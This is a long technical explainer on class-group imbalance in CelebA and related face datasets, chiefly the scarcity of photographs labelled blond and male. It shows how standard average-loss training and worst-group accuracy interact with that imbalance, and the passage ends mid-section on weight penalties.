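# Class-Group Imbalance in CelebA and Other Face-Attribute Datasets, and What It Does to Standard Training

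## What are CelebA, standard training and group accuracy?

CelebA is a public collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with labels for traits such as smiling, wearing glasses or having blond hair. Researchers use it to train and test image classifiers, and it has become the usual dataset for studying classifiers that are accurate overall but inaccurate for a particular group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network on CelebA to tell whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. The network classified 94.8% of the test photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

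Only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs in the training set show blond men. Such very unequal numbers across combinations of a trait and a personal characteristic are called class-group imbalance. Rarity is the obvious suspected cause of the failure, but these photographs could also have less reliable labels or be harder to classify.

### Where the photographs and labels come from

Liu, Luo and colleagues built CelebA at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and described it in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014; published at a conference in 2015, the year most citations give). They wanted to develop a system that finds a face in an ordinary photograph and predicts its attributes, not to study fairness, and they needed far more labelled faces than any public dataset then offered. They took the images from CelebFaces, an existing face-recognition collection. *Deep Learning Face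 Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (2014) reports that the enlarged version, CelebFaces+, contains 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, gathered from the Internet. CelebA's official page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists the same figures, an average of about twenty images per person. According to the page, the dataset may be used only for non-commercial research, and the laboratory does not own the images.

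Every CelebA image comes with forty yes-or-no attributes and the positions of five points on the face. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists all forty attributes, including "Eyeglasses", "Wearing_Hat", "Big_Nose" and "Attractive". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, describes the attributes as ranging from highly subjective ones, such as attractiveness, to more objective ones, such as black hair. Blond hair is presumably one of the more objective attributes, although labelling it still requires a judgment about where dark blond ends and brown begins.

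Who assigned the labels is not well documented. Liu and colleagues credit them only to "a professional labeling company". *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) notes that the dataset came with no account of the procedure and no estimate of how accurate the labels are. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports, from emails with Ziwei Liu, the first author of the CelebA paper, that 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, from mainland China, did the work over three months. The same paper gives a rate of about 70 images an hour per person, which does not follow from those figures. Fifty people sharing 202,599 images would label about 4,050 each, which is fewer than ten an hour over three months of eight-hour days. The rate would reach 70 only if roughly ten people labelled every image.

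The official split has 162,770 images for training, 19,867 for validation and 19,962 for testing. Liu and colleagues divided the images by person, with about 8,000 people in the training set and 1,000 in each of the others, so nobody in the test set appears in the training set. A network therefore cannot score well on the test set by memorising what particular people's hair looks like. Researchers now use the validation set for model selection, which means choosing settings and deciding when to stop training.

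Liu and colleagues reported one accuracy figure per attribute. Accuracy was 95% for blond hair and averaged 87% over all forty attributes, so blond hair looked like one of the easier ones. Several years later, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network that had almost the same overall accuracy on blond hair. A single accuracy figure does not show whose photographs are among the 5% that were misclassified.

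### How blond hair became a standard test

Sagawa and colleagues wanted datasets in which the label usually occurs with an attribute that should not matter. They built one, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that in training 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. CelebA already had such a pairing, so they used its "Blond_Hair" attribute as the label and "Male" as the accompanying attribute, and kept the official split. They could create a more balanced test set for Waterbirds, but they could not produce extra photographs of blond men, so accuracy for that group is measured only on those already in the CelebA test set.

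They also published their code and data scripts, which must have helped the task spread. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues used the task again in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) to study the effect of model size. It is still heavily used. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) has the same split and the same 1,387 blond men, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists the task among four "widely used benchmarks". *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) extends it beyond networks trained on CelebA, to models that match pictures with written descriptions and receive no training on the task. Accuracy is still typically lowest for blond men.

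The notation is simple. Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its target label, the trait the model is to predict: $y = 1$ for blond, $y = 0$ for not blond. Write $a$ for the sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic that should not drive the prediction. Many papers call it the spurious attribute. Here $a$ is CelebA's "Male" annotation, with $a = 1$ for male and $a = 0$ for female. A group is then a pair,

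$$g = (y, a),$$

and since each part takes two values there are four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men.

The "Male" label records how somebody classified a face from its appearance. Park and He (2026) stress in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that it does not record the person's biological sex or gender identity. "Blond men" is shorthand for photographs labeled both blond and male.

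In CelebA most blond people are women, so knowing $a$ helps in guessing $y$. This is a spurious correlation, which means a real association between label and attribute in the training data that a model should not base its decisions on. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that relying on such a correlation can improve performance as long as the test data resemble the training data.

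The same paper also distinguishes core features from spurious ones, using a photograph of a boat. The boat is the core feature because it determines the label. The blue background is a spurious feature, which tends to appear with boats and may be an easier shortcut for the network to learn. In the CelebA task, the core feature is hair colour, and the spurious features are anything else in the picture that indicates the "Male" label, such as a beard or lipstick. A network that relies on the beard may still have learned to detect hair colour. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) draws on evidence, gathered since the 2019 result, that networks trained in the standard way often encode both kinds of feature, and that much of the failure may lie in the final layer, which turns the features into a decision. Retraining that layer alone can substantially improve accuracy on minority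 groups.

### What standard training minimises

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. "Risk" means expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average runs over the examples actually in hand. With $n$ training images, ERM looks for

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\Theta$ for all the values they could take. The pair $(x_i, y_i)$ is the $i$-th training image and its label. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model with weights $\theta$ does on that image. In classification, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. For a blond person, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "blond" a probability of 0.9, and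 about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. The symbol $\arg\min$ means the weights that make the average loss smallest.

In practice, a computer approaches that minimum in small steps. It takes a batch of images (128 at a time in the 2019 experiment), computes their average loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss, and moves on to the next batch. The ERM formula does not include the attribute $a$, and it counts all $n$ images equally, whatever their group.

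Sagawa and colleagues compared this with a different objective:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

The inner sum now runs only over the $n_g$ images whose group $g_i$ is $g$. This gives one average loss per group. The maximum over $\mathcal{G}$, the set of all four groups, selects the largest of these averages, and the model is trained to reduce it. This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

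The long name reflects the method's goal, which is to find the model weights with the lowest worst-case expected loss when the proportions of the four groups are unknown. The model might meet mostly blond men, or hardly any. For any mixture, the expected loss is a weighted average of the four group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst possible mixture therefore consists entirely of the worst group, and guarding against that mixture guards against all the others. Unlike ERM, the method requires a group label for every training image. Neither method gives the model the group of a test image.

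### Overall accuracy and accuracy by group

Average accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy applies the same count to each group separately and keeps the lowest result:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{Acc}_g(f),$$

where $f$ is the trained classifier and $\text{Acc}_g(f)$ its accuracy on group $g$. Some papers report the mirror image, worst-group error, so that an accuracy of 41.1% becomes an error of 58.9%.

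An invented example shows how far the two measures can drift apart. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 photographs and a classifier produces these results:

| Group | Photographs | Classified as blond | Classified as not blond | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 140 | 119 | 21 | 85% |
| Blond men | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Non-blond women | 450 | 18 | 432 | 96% |
| Non-blond men | 400 | 4 | 396 | 99% |
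| All | 1,000 | 145 | 855 | 95.1% |

The classifier is right 951 times, so its average accuracy is 95.1%, while its worst-group accuracy is 40%. The average barely depends on how the classifier does on the blond men. It would be 94.7% if the classifier got all of them wrong and 95.7% if it got all of them right.

Splitting the results by gender alone also hides the problem. The classifier is right on 400 of the 410 men (98%) and 551 of the 590 women (93%), which wrongly suggests that women are the worse-served group. Splitting by hair colour alone gives 82% for blond people and 97% for everyone else, which shows that accuracy is lower for blond people but not that the errors fall disproportionately on blond men. Their 40% accuracy appears only when the results are split by both the label (hair colour) and the attribute (gender).

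Fairness research has a measure of its own that crosses them. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define equalized odds as the condition that, among people with the same true label, the prediction does not depend on the sensitive attribute. With $\hat{y}$ for the model's prediction, this means

$$\Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid a = 0, y) = \Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid a = 1, y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

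For $y = 1$, the formula compares true positive rates, the shares of blond women and blond men whom the model correctly calls blond. For $y = 0$, it compares false positive rates, the shares of non-blond women and non-blond men whom the model wrongly calls blond. The invented classifier fails both comparisons, with true positive rates of 85% and 40% and false positive rates of 4% and 1%.

Equalized odds and worst-group accuracy use the same four numbers, but equalized odds depends only on the differences between them. A program that labels every photograph "not blond" satisfies it perfectly, because the rate of "blond" labels is zero in all four groups. In the invented test set, that program would have an average accuracy of 85% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. A high worst-group accuracy also limits the differences: if no group falls below 95%, no two groups can be more than five points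 apart.

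## How does combining a label with gender create very small groups?

In CelebA's training set, the largest of the four groups is about fifty times the size of the smallest. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give these counts (the percentages are shares of the whole training set):

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
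| Blond | 22,880 (14.1%) | 1,387 (0.85%) | 24,267 (14.9%) |
| Not blond | 71,629 (44.0%) | 66,874 (41.1%) | 138,503 (85.1%) |
| Total | 94,509 (58.1%) | 68,261 (41.9%) | 162,770 |

The other two parts of CelebA are just as skewed. *ExMap* (2024) lists 182 blond men in the validation set and 180 in the test set, or about 0.9% of each.

There are even fewer individual blond men than photographs of them. At about twenty images per person, the 1,387 photographs would show roughly 70 men if each were blond in every picture. The true number is probably higher, because a man may be blond in only some of his photographs. The same calculation gives about nine men for the 180 test photographs.

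### Three causes of the small number

Neither men nor blond people are especially rare in CelebA. Men make up 41.9% of the training images and blond people 14.9%. If hair colour and gender were independent, the expected number of blond men would be

$$162{,}770 \times \frac{24{,}267}{162{,}770} \times \frac{68{,}261}{162{,}770} \approx 10{,}177.$$

(It is a coincidence that this equals the number of celebrities in CelebA.) The actual number is about a seventh of that.

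The calculation can start one step earlier, from four groups of equal size. Three things then reduce the number of blond men:

| Step | Blond men | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups are equal | 40,693 | |
| Only 14.9% of the images show blond people | 12,134 | 3.4 |
| Only 41.9% of the images show men | 10,177 | 1.2 |
| Men are blond much less often than women | 1,387 | 7.3 |

The three divisors multiply to about 29. The association between hair colour and gender reduces the number of blond men the most, followed by the rarity of blond hair, while the shortage of men has little effect. Without the association, blond men would still be the smallest group, but there would be over 10,000 photographs of them.

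The association between blond hair and gender is also lopsided. In the training set, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond. Women make up 94.3% of blond people, while non-blond people divide almost evenly, with 48.3% men. Knowing only that a person is not blond therefore tells you very little about their gender, but guessing "not blond" for every man is right 98% of the time.

### Four kinds of imbalance

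Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, set out a general scheme for such problems, as part of a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets. They treat an image $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, here the hair, and an attribute $a$, here gender. Bayes' theorem gives $P(y \mid x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)/P(x)$. Replacing $x$ with the pair $(x_{\text{core}}, a)$ and splitting the probabilities yields

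$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core term}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute term}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class term}}.$$

For the label "blond", the core term is large when hair like that in the picture is much more common among blond people than in general. For people whose hair looks the same, the attribute term compares how common the pictured person's gender is among those who are blond with how common it is overall. The class term is the share of people who are blond.

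CelebA's counts illustrate the last two terms. If we leave the hair out of the attribute term, its value for a blond man is the share of men among blond people (5.7%) divided by the share of men overall (41.9%), or 0.136, the same factor of about a seventh as before. Multiplying this by the class term, 0.149, gives 0.020, the share of men who are blond. For a blond woman, the attribute term is 94.3% divided by 58.1%, or 1.62, and the product is 0.242. So before we take the hair into account, the probability of "blond" is about twelve times as high for a woman as for a man.

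Gender is informative only when the hair is ambiguous, for instance when its color is between dark blond and light brown or the photograph is badly lit. If the hair always determined the label, the attribute term for the correct label would equal 1, and gender would add nothing.

Yang and colleagues use these terms to define four basic types of what they call subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of groups between training and use:

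| Type | What happens in the training data | Term affected | Example with hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute value is much more common with one label than in general | Attribute | Most blond people are women |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much more common than another for the same label | Attribute | Women far outnumber men at every hair colour |
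| Class imbalance | One label is much more common than another | Class | Most people are not blond |
| Attribute generalization | An attribute value is missing in training but appears in testing | Attribute | The training set contains no men |

Real datasets often combine several types. Yang and colleagues assign CelebA to two, spurious correlation and class imbalance. They do not list attribute imbalance because the shares of women and men differ by only 16 percentage points, while those of non-blond and blond people differ by 70. These gaps are consistent with the divisors of 1.2 and 3.4 above.

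Cramér's V measures how strongly two attributes are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It is 0.31 for blond hair and gender in CelebA, against 0.87 for the artificial Waterbirds dataset. The CelebA value is low partly because Cramér's V also depends on how many blond people and how many men the dataset contains. With CelebA's totals, it would be only 0.36 even if none of the men were blond.

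Yang and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that holds in the training data but not in the test data. CelebA fits this part of the definition poorly, because its official test set has nearly the same correlation as its training set. The shift comes only from using worst-group accuracy, which evaluates a model as if it might be used only on blond men.

### Other attributes

Other CelebA attributes besides blond hair also form very small groups when combined with gender. *CAT* (Li and Abd-Almageed, 2022) reports how often the attributes occur among women and among men, and *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) gives their overall frequencies. The table shows a selection. Except for blond men, the group sizes are approximations calculated from published rates.

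| Attribute | Share of all training images | Share of women | Share of men | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48.0% | 54% | 40% | 27,000 smiling men |
| Lipstick | 47.0% | 80% | 1% | 700 men with lipstick |
| Heavy makeup | 38.4% | 66% | 0% | Under 350 men with heavy makeup |
| Blond hair | 14.9% | 24% | 2% | 1,387 blond men |
| Narrow eyes | 11.6% | 11% | 12% | 8,000 men with narrow eyes |
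| Grey hair | 4.2% | 1% | 9% | 1,000 grey-haired women |
| Moustache | 4.1% | 0% | 10% | 3 women with moustaches |
| Bald | 2.3% | 0% | 5% | 14 bald women |

Nearly half of all the images show lipstick, so there is almost no class imbalance, but lipstick is so strongly associated with women that very few images show men wearing it. Narrow eyes are much rarer overall but about equally common in women and men, and the smallest group still has about 8,000 images. With grey hair, unlike blond hair, women are the minority group, and there are even fewer grey-haired women than blond men.

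The table shows what percentage of women and men have each attribute. For example, 80% of women wear lipstick. The percentage of images with an attribute that show women or men can be very different. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for removing unwanted concepts from image models, reports that 99.96% of the 6,642 training images with a moustache show men. Only 10% of men have one, however. For lipstick the link is strong in both directions, since 99% of the images with lipstick show women, according to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019). That paper also reports that women make up 94% of the images with blond hair and 65% of those with a smile.

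Only about three women are labelled as having a moustache, so the problem is close to attribute generalization, where a combination is missing altogether. This whole group could be the result of a few wrong labels.

Groups shrink further when researchers cross more than two attributes. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible groups, and the photographs are not spread evenly across them. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that 98.7% of blond people have the label "No_Beard". That leaves about 315 training photographs of blond people with a beard.

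### Why equal numbers of men and women are not enough

Including as many men as women leaves most of the imbalance between blond women and blond men. Li and Abd-Almageed balanced gender by keeping all 68,261 men and choosing 68,261 of the 94,509 women. Removing women at random keeps the share who are blond at about 24%, so the new training set has about 16,500 blond women and the same 1,387 blond men. The ratio falls from about 16 to 1 to about 12 to 1. Their classifier still recognised blond hair much less well in men, and they conclude that balancing gender alone does not guarantee fairness.

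Balancing hair colour alone does not fix the gender imbalance either. Yazdan Parast and colleagues use a version of CelebA with a balanced split between blond and non-blond people, but it still has 1,387 blond men, compared with 11,841 non-blond men.

It is even possible to balance both and still have tiny groups. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also built a smaller training set, CelebA*, with these numbers:

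| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |
| Not blond | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Total | 5,100 | 5,100 | 10,200 |

A dataset can have as many men as women, and as many blond people as non-blond people, and still have a strong association between gender and hair colour. Two of the four groups could be about fifty times smaller than the other two, in which case guessing hair colour from gender alone would be right for 98% of the images.

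The association disappears when the proportion of men is the same among blond and non-blond people. Li and Abd-Almageed require equal numbers of men and women within each label, a stricter condition that they derive from equalized odds. Blond people could still be rare in such a dataset, so making all four groups the same size also requires equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. Balancing a dataset gets harder with more attributes, because selecting photographs to balance one attribute can leave another as skewed as before.

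### Other face datasets

Collecting many more photographs does not necessarily fill the small groups. MAAD-Face (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020), built from an existing collection, has 3.3 million images, about sixteen times as many as CelebA. But it has only about twice as many images labelled with a moustache (about 16,600, compared with 8,417) and fewer labelled with a goatee (about 9,200, compared with 12,716).

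The labelling method explains part of this. Terhörst and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA and on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older face dataset, and used them to label the new images. They ran each classifier 100 times per image with different parts of the network switched off, and dropped a label when the predictions were not confident and consistent enough. This makes the remaining labels more accurate, but leaves many images with no label for moustaches or goatees. Unusual combinations could also lose labels more often, if the classifiers are less confident about people who look unlike most of their training examples.

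MORPH is a useful comparison because it consists of mugshot-style photographs, not pictures of celebrities. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) combined two commercial classifiers to detect facial hair in it:

| | Images with facial hair | Images without |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 24,958 | 10,646 |
| White women | 2 | 10,938 |
| Black men | 50,570 | 5,640 |
| Black women | 132 | 24,721 |

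Some of the 134 images of women with facial hair may well be classifier mistakes. Either way, the group is almost empty in MORPH too, so the lack of women with moustaches in CelebA probably has little to do with its subjects being celebrities. Makeup and blond hair are different because they depend heavily on how people choose to look.

### How celebrity photographs produce the skew

Celebrities are not a random sample of the population, and they often pose for photographs with professional styling. To find the resulting patterns, Park and He computed the correlation between every pair of CelebA attributes, except the subjective "Attractive" label, and grouped attributes that tend to occur together. Blond hair clustered with heavy makeup, lipstick, earrings, necklaces, wavy hair and "Young". The "Male" label clustered with moustaches, grey hair, receding hairlines, eyeglasses and neckties.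 The correlation with "Male" is −0.789 for lipstick and −0.667 for heavy makeup, where −1 would mean the two never occur together.

A photograph of a blond man in CelebA typically lacks the lipstick and makeup, and often the earrings, that usually accompany blond hair in this dataset. Balancing the data for one of these attributes would not necessarily balance it for the others.

Park and He connect the clusters with older research on film, advertising and television news, which found that women on screen tend to be young and adorned, while men can look older and more formal. In one film analysis they cite, the main female characters were mostly in their twenties and thirties, and the main male characters in their thirties and forties. Similarly, 88% of the women in CelebA are labelled "Young", compared with 64% of the men. This would help explain why grey-haired women are so scarce. The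 gender gap in blond hair is most likely due to dye, although CelebA has no label that separates dyed from natural hair.

The people who labelled the images may have added to the skew. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) found that the use of some labels, including "Young", depended on the person's perceived gender. If labellers called the same shade of hair blond on a woman and light brown on a man, the group of blond men would be smaller. Park and He could not separate the effects of selection, styling and labelling. They suggest that future studies compare women and men whose appearance otherwise matches.

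## Why does minimising average loss neglect a small group?

Blond men make up only 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so a model that misclassifies all of them loses just 0.85 percentage points of average training accuracy. Even so, misclassifying them lowers the average loss only if doing well on them would make the model worse on other people. This trade-off doesn't arise when the model can fit every image, but it does when the model is too constrained to fit them all or when some photographs leave the hair colour uncertain.

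### How much each group counts

The average loss that ERM minimises splits into one part per group. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on the $n_g$ images of group $g$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) = \sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta).$$

In CelebA this comes to

$$0.440\,L_{\text{non-blond women}} + 0.411\,L_{\text{non-blond men}} + 0.141\,L_{\text{blond women}} + 0.0085\,L_{\text{blond men}}.$$

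Reducing the average loss on blond men by 1 lowers the overall average by 0.0085, about as much as reducing the average loss on non-blond women by 0.02. A random training batch of 128 images contains about one blond man on average, and a third of batches contain none.

Other losses also give larger groups more weight. One example is a contrastive loss, which trains a network to represent images with the same label similarly. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) found this in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* by rewriting the loss as a sum over groups.

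If one setting of the model's weights minimised the loss of all four groups at once, it would also minimise the weighted sum, however small any group's share was. An extreme case of conflict between groups is a model that can detect gender but not hair colour. It has to give every man the same probability of being blond, and the average loss is lowest when that probability is 2%, the share of men who are blond. Each blond man then has a loss of about 3.9, and each non-blond man a loss of about 0.02. Blond men account for four-fifths of the total loss on men, yet a higher probability would add more loss for the 66,874 non-blond men than it would remove for the 1,387 blond men.

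### When the hair colour is uncertain

A real network can detect hair colour, but not equally well in every photograph. Let $h$ stand for what the hair looks like in a picture. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the person is blond:

$$\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid h,a)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid h,a)} = \frac{P(h\mid\text{blond})}{P(h\mid\text{not blond})}\times\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid a)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid a)}.$$

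The first factor on the right is the evidence from the hair. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on gender $a$. In the training set, the odds against being blond are about 3.1 to 1 for women (71,629 to 22,880) and 48 to 1 for men (66,874 to 1,387).

Suppose that the hair in a photograph is ten times as likely if the person is blond as if not. For a woman, the odds become 10 to 3.1 in favour of blond, a probability of 76%. For a man with the same hair they are 10 to 48, or 17%. Other strengths of evidence give these results:

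| How many times likelier the hair is if the person is blond | Probability of blond for a woman | Probability of blond for a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 24% | 2% |
| 3 | 49% | 6% |
| 10 | 76% | 17% |
| 30 | 91% | 38% |
| 100 | 97% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 95% |

The formula assumes that, among people with the same label, the look of the hair does not depend on gender. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) makes the same kind of assumption about core and spurious features in general, and calls such features complementary. The assumption may not hold exactly in CelebA. If the labellers applied "blond" more readily to women, the men labelled blond would mostly have clearly blond hair. Ambiguous hair would then be weaker evidence that a man is blond, and the probability that he is would fall below 17%.

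A classifier that picks the likelier label will call a woman blond once the evidence exceeds 3.1 to 1, but a man only once it exceeds 48 to 1. Between those two thresholds, it gives women and men with the same hair different labels. This makes it more accurate on average. Suppose that a tenth of blond people have hair for which the evidence is exactly 10 to 1. By the definition of that ratio, a hundredth of non-blond people have such hair too:

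| Group | Photographs with such hair | Correct if the classifier ignores gender | Correct if it uses gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 2,288 | 2,288 | 2,288 |
| Blond men | 139 | 139 | 0 |
| Non-blond women | 716 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-blond men | 669 | 0 | 669 |
| All | 3,812 | 2,427 (64%) | 2,957 (78%) |

A classifier that ignores gender is most accurate on these photographs when it labels everyone blond. One that uses gender labels the men not blond instead. This corrects the errors on 669 non-blond men but misclassifies all 139 blond men, and accuracy on these photographs rises by 14 percentage points.

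Minimising cross-entropy leads to the same behaviour. If a share $p$ of the people who look a certain way are blond, a model that gives them probability $q$ of being blond has expected loss $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=p$. A model that minimised average loss perfectly would therefore give the woman 76% and the man 17%. More training photographs in the same proportions would only bring a real model closer to those figures. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* explains that minimising average error leads a model to use any feature that is informative on average, and that a model restricted to stable features is unlikely to be the best for any particular setting.

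That paper illustrates the point with coloured handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that ignores colour can't beat 75% accuracy, however well it reads the digits. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, but that relationship may change in other data.

However, the odds argument explains only errors on blond men whose hair gives evidence weaker than 48 to 1. Plainly blond hair in a well-lit photograph should give much stronger evidence than that, so a model that misclassifies a man in such a photograph must have some other problem.

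### What a network learns first

Networks approach the minimum of the loss gradually, and they may learn to use gender before they learn to use hair. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in a simple linear classifier. In the paper's model, the data form two clusters of equal size. The same rule determines the label in both, but most examples in one cluster are positive and most in the other are negative, so the cluster alone is enough to classify 90% of examples correctly.

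The classifier learned the difference between the clusters first, even though the true rule is more accurate. In Jain and colleagues' formulas, how fast the classifier learns along a direction depends on how much the data vary along it. With the values they chose, the distance between the clusters was so large that the classifier learned it about 160 times as fast as the rest of the rule. Later it stopped relying on this shortcut and learned the true rule almost perfectly. They also trained networks on CelebA, where the group a network favoured could change during training, though not for every pair of attributes.

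Two theory papers from June 2026 extend this to neural networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows that a network's performance on minority examples can initially get worse. The label $y$ and the attribute $a$ each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and $a=y$ in a share $\alpha$ of the training examples, which form the majority. The strengths of the core and spurious features, $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$, measure how much a training step on one example changes the output for others through each feature.

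At the start, the network's output is zero on average, which means that it favours neither label. Every training example then pushes the output towards its own label with equal force. The pushes through the core feature all agree. Through the spurious feature, majority and minority examples push in opposite directions, and only a fraction $\alpha-(1-\alpha)=2\alpha-1$ of the effect remains. The output in favour of an example's correct label therefore starts to change at the rate

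$$\tfrac12\left[\beta^c+(2\alpha-1)\beta^s\right]\ \text{for the majority,}\qquad \tfrac12\left[\beta^c-(2\alpha-1)\beta^s\right]\ \text{for the minority.}$$

If $(2\alpha-1)\beta^s>\beta^c$, the second rate is negative. The network's predictions for minority examples then move towards the wrong label, and their loss rises above its starting value of $\log 2$ (about 0.69) while the majority's loss falls.

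The proof assumes that the network is extremely wide, that it has separate parts for the core and spurious features, and that each feature has the same strength in every example. It covers only an initial period of unspecified length. Fazla and Hashemi also observed a related effect in an ordinary image network trained on Waterbirds. For landbirds on land backgrounds, the output based on the background alone settled much faster than the output based on the bird alone.

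CelebA fits this theory less well than Waterbirds does. In Waterbirds, $\alpha$ is 0.95, so minority examples get worse once the spurious feature is about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. In CelebA, the spurious feature would have to be about ten times as strong, because the examples that follow the pattern, blond women and non-blond men, make up only 55% of the training set. That share is low because non-blond women, the largest group, count as a minority in this scheme. Fazla and Hashemi did not test their method on CelebA.

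LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, drop the assumption of separate parts and track a small two-layer network through training. Each example is a list of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share $\lambda$ of examples, the minority. The remaining entries are noise.

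The network's weights on the shortcut grow exponentially, and its predictions soon depend on almost nothing else. It then classifies the majority correctly and with growing confidence, so the loss on those examples falls nearly to zero. They then barely change the weights, which leaves little training signal for learning the XOR rule. As $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. Without the shortcut, roughly the same amount of training would be enough to learn the rule.

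This proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the share fixed and large enough in simulations, the weights on the shortcut first grew and then shrank, and some parts of the network learned the XOR rule. For an idealised network with a single unit, they calculated that the rule gains on the shortcut at a rate of

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

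This is about 0.40 for a minority of 10% and 0.09 for a minority of 1%, so the delay is more than four times as long for the smaller minority. On this account, a small group does worst if training stops early.

The CelebA results of Sagawa and colleagues are consistent with that. After one pass through the training set, their ERM network's training accuracy was 91.3% on average but 14.2% on the worst group. The average implies that the network already recognised over 40% of blond women. Worst-group test accuracy was 25.0% after that first pass and rose to 41.1% after all 50. These figures do not prove that the network learned gender before hair colour, because a network that is still bad at judging hair has only weak evidence of its colour, and the odds argument alone then predicts that it will miss most blond men. Their network had also been trained on other images beforehand, whereas the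 theories describe networks that start from random weights.

Models do not always learn the spurious feature first. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied how simple the spurious feature was and how closely it matched the label. Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations slowed the learning of core features, but the models did not always learn the two kinds of feature in separate phases. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) reports both orders. On an artificially biased version of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, accuracy on examples that went against the bias started very low and rose slowly. In another experiment, the models began to use group membership only late in training. The order presumably depends on which feature is easier to learn, and hair colour is itself a fairly simple visual feature.

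### When the model cannot fit every image

Researchers can stop a network from fitting every training example by adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the loss, where $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the penalty and keeps the weights smaller. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the minority share above.)

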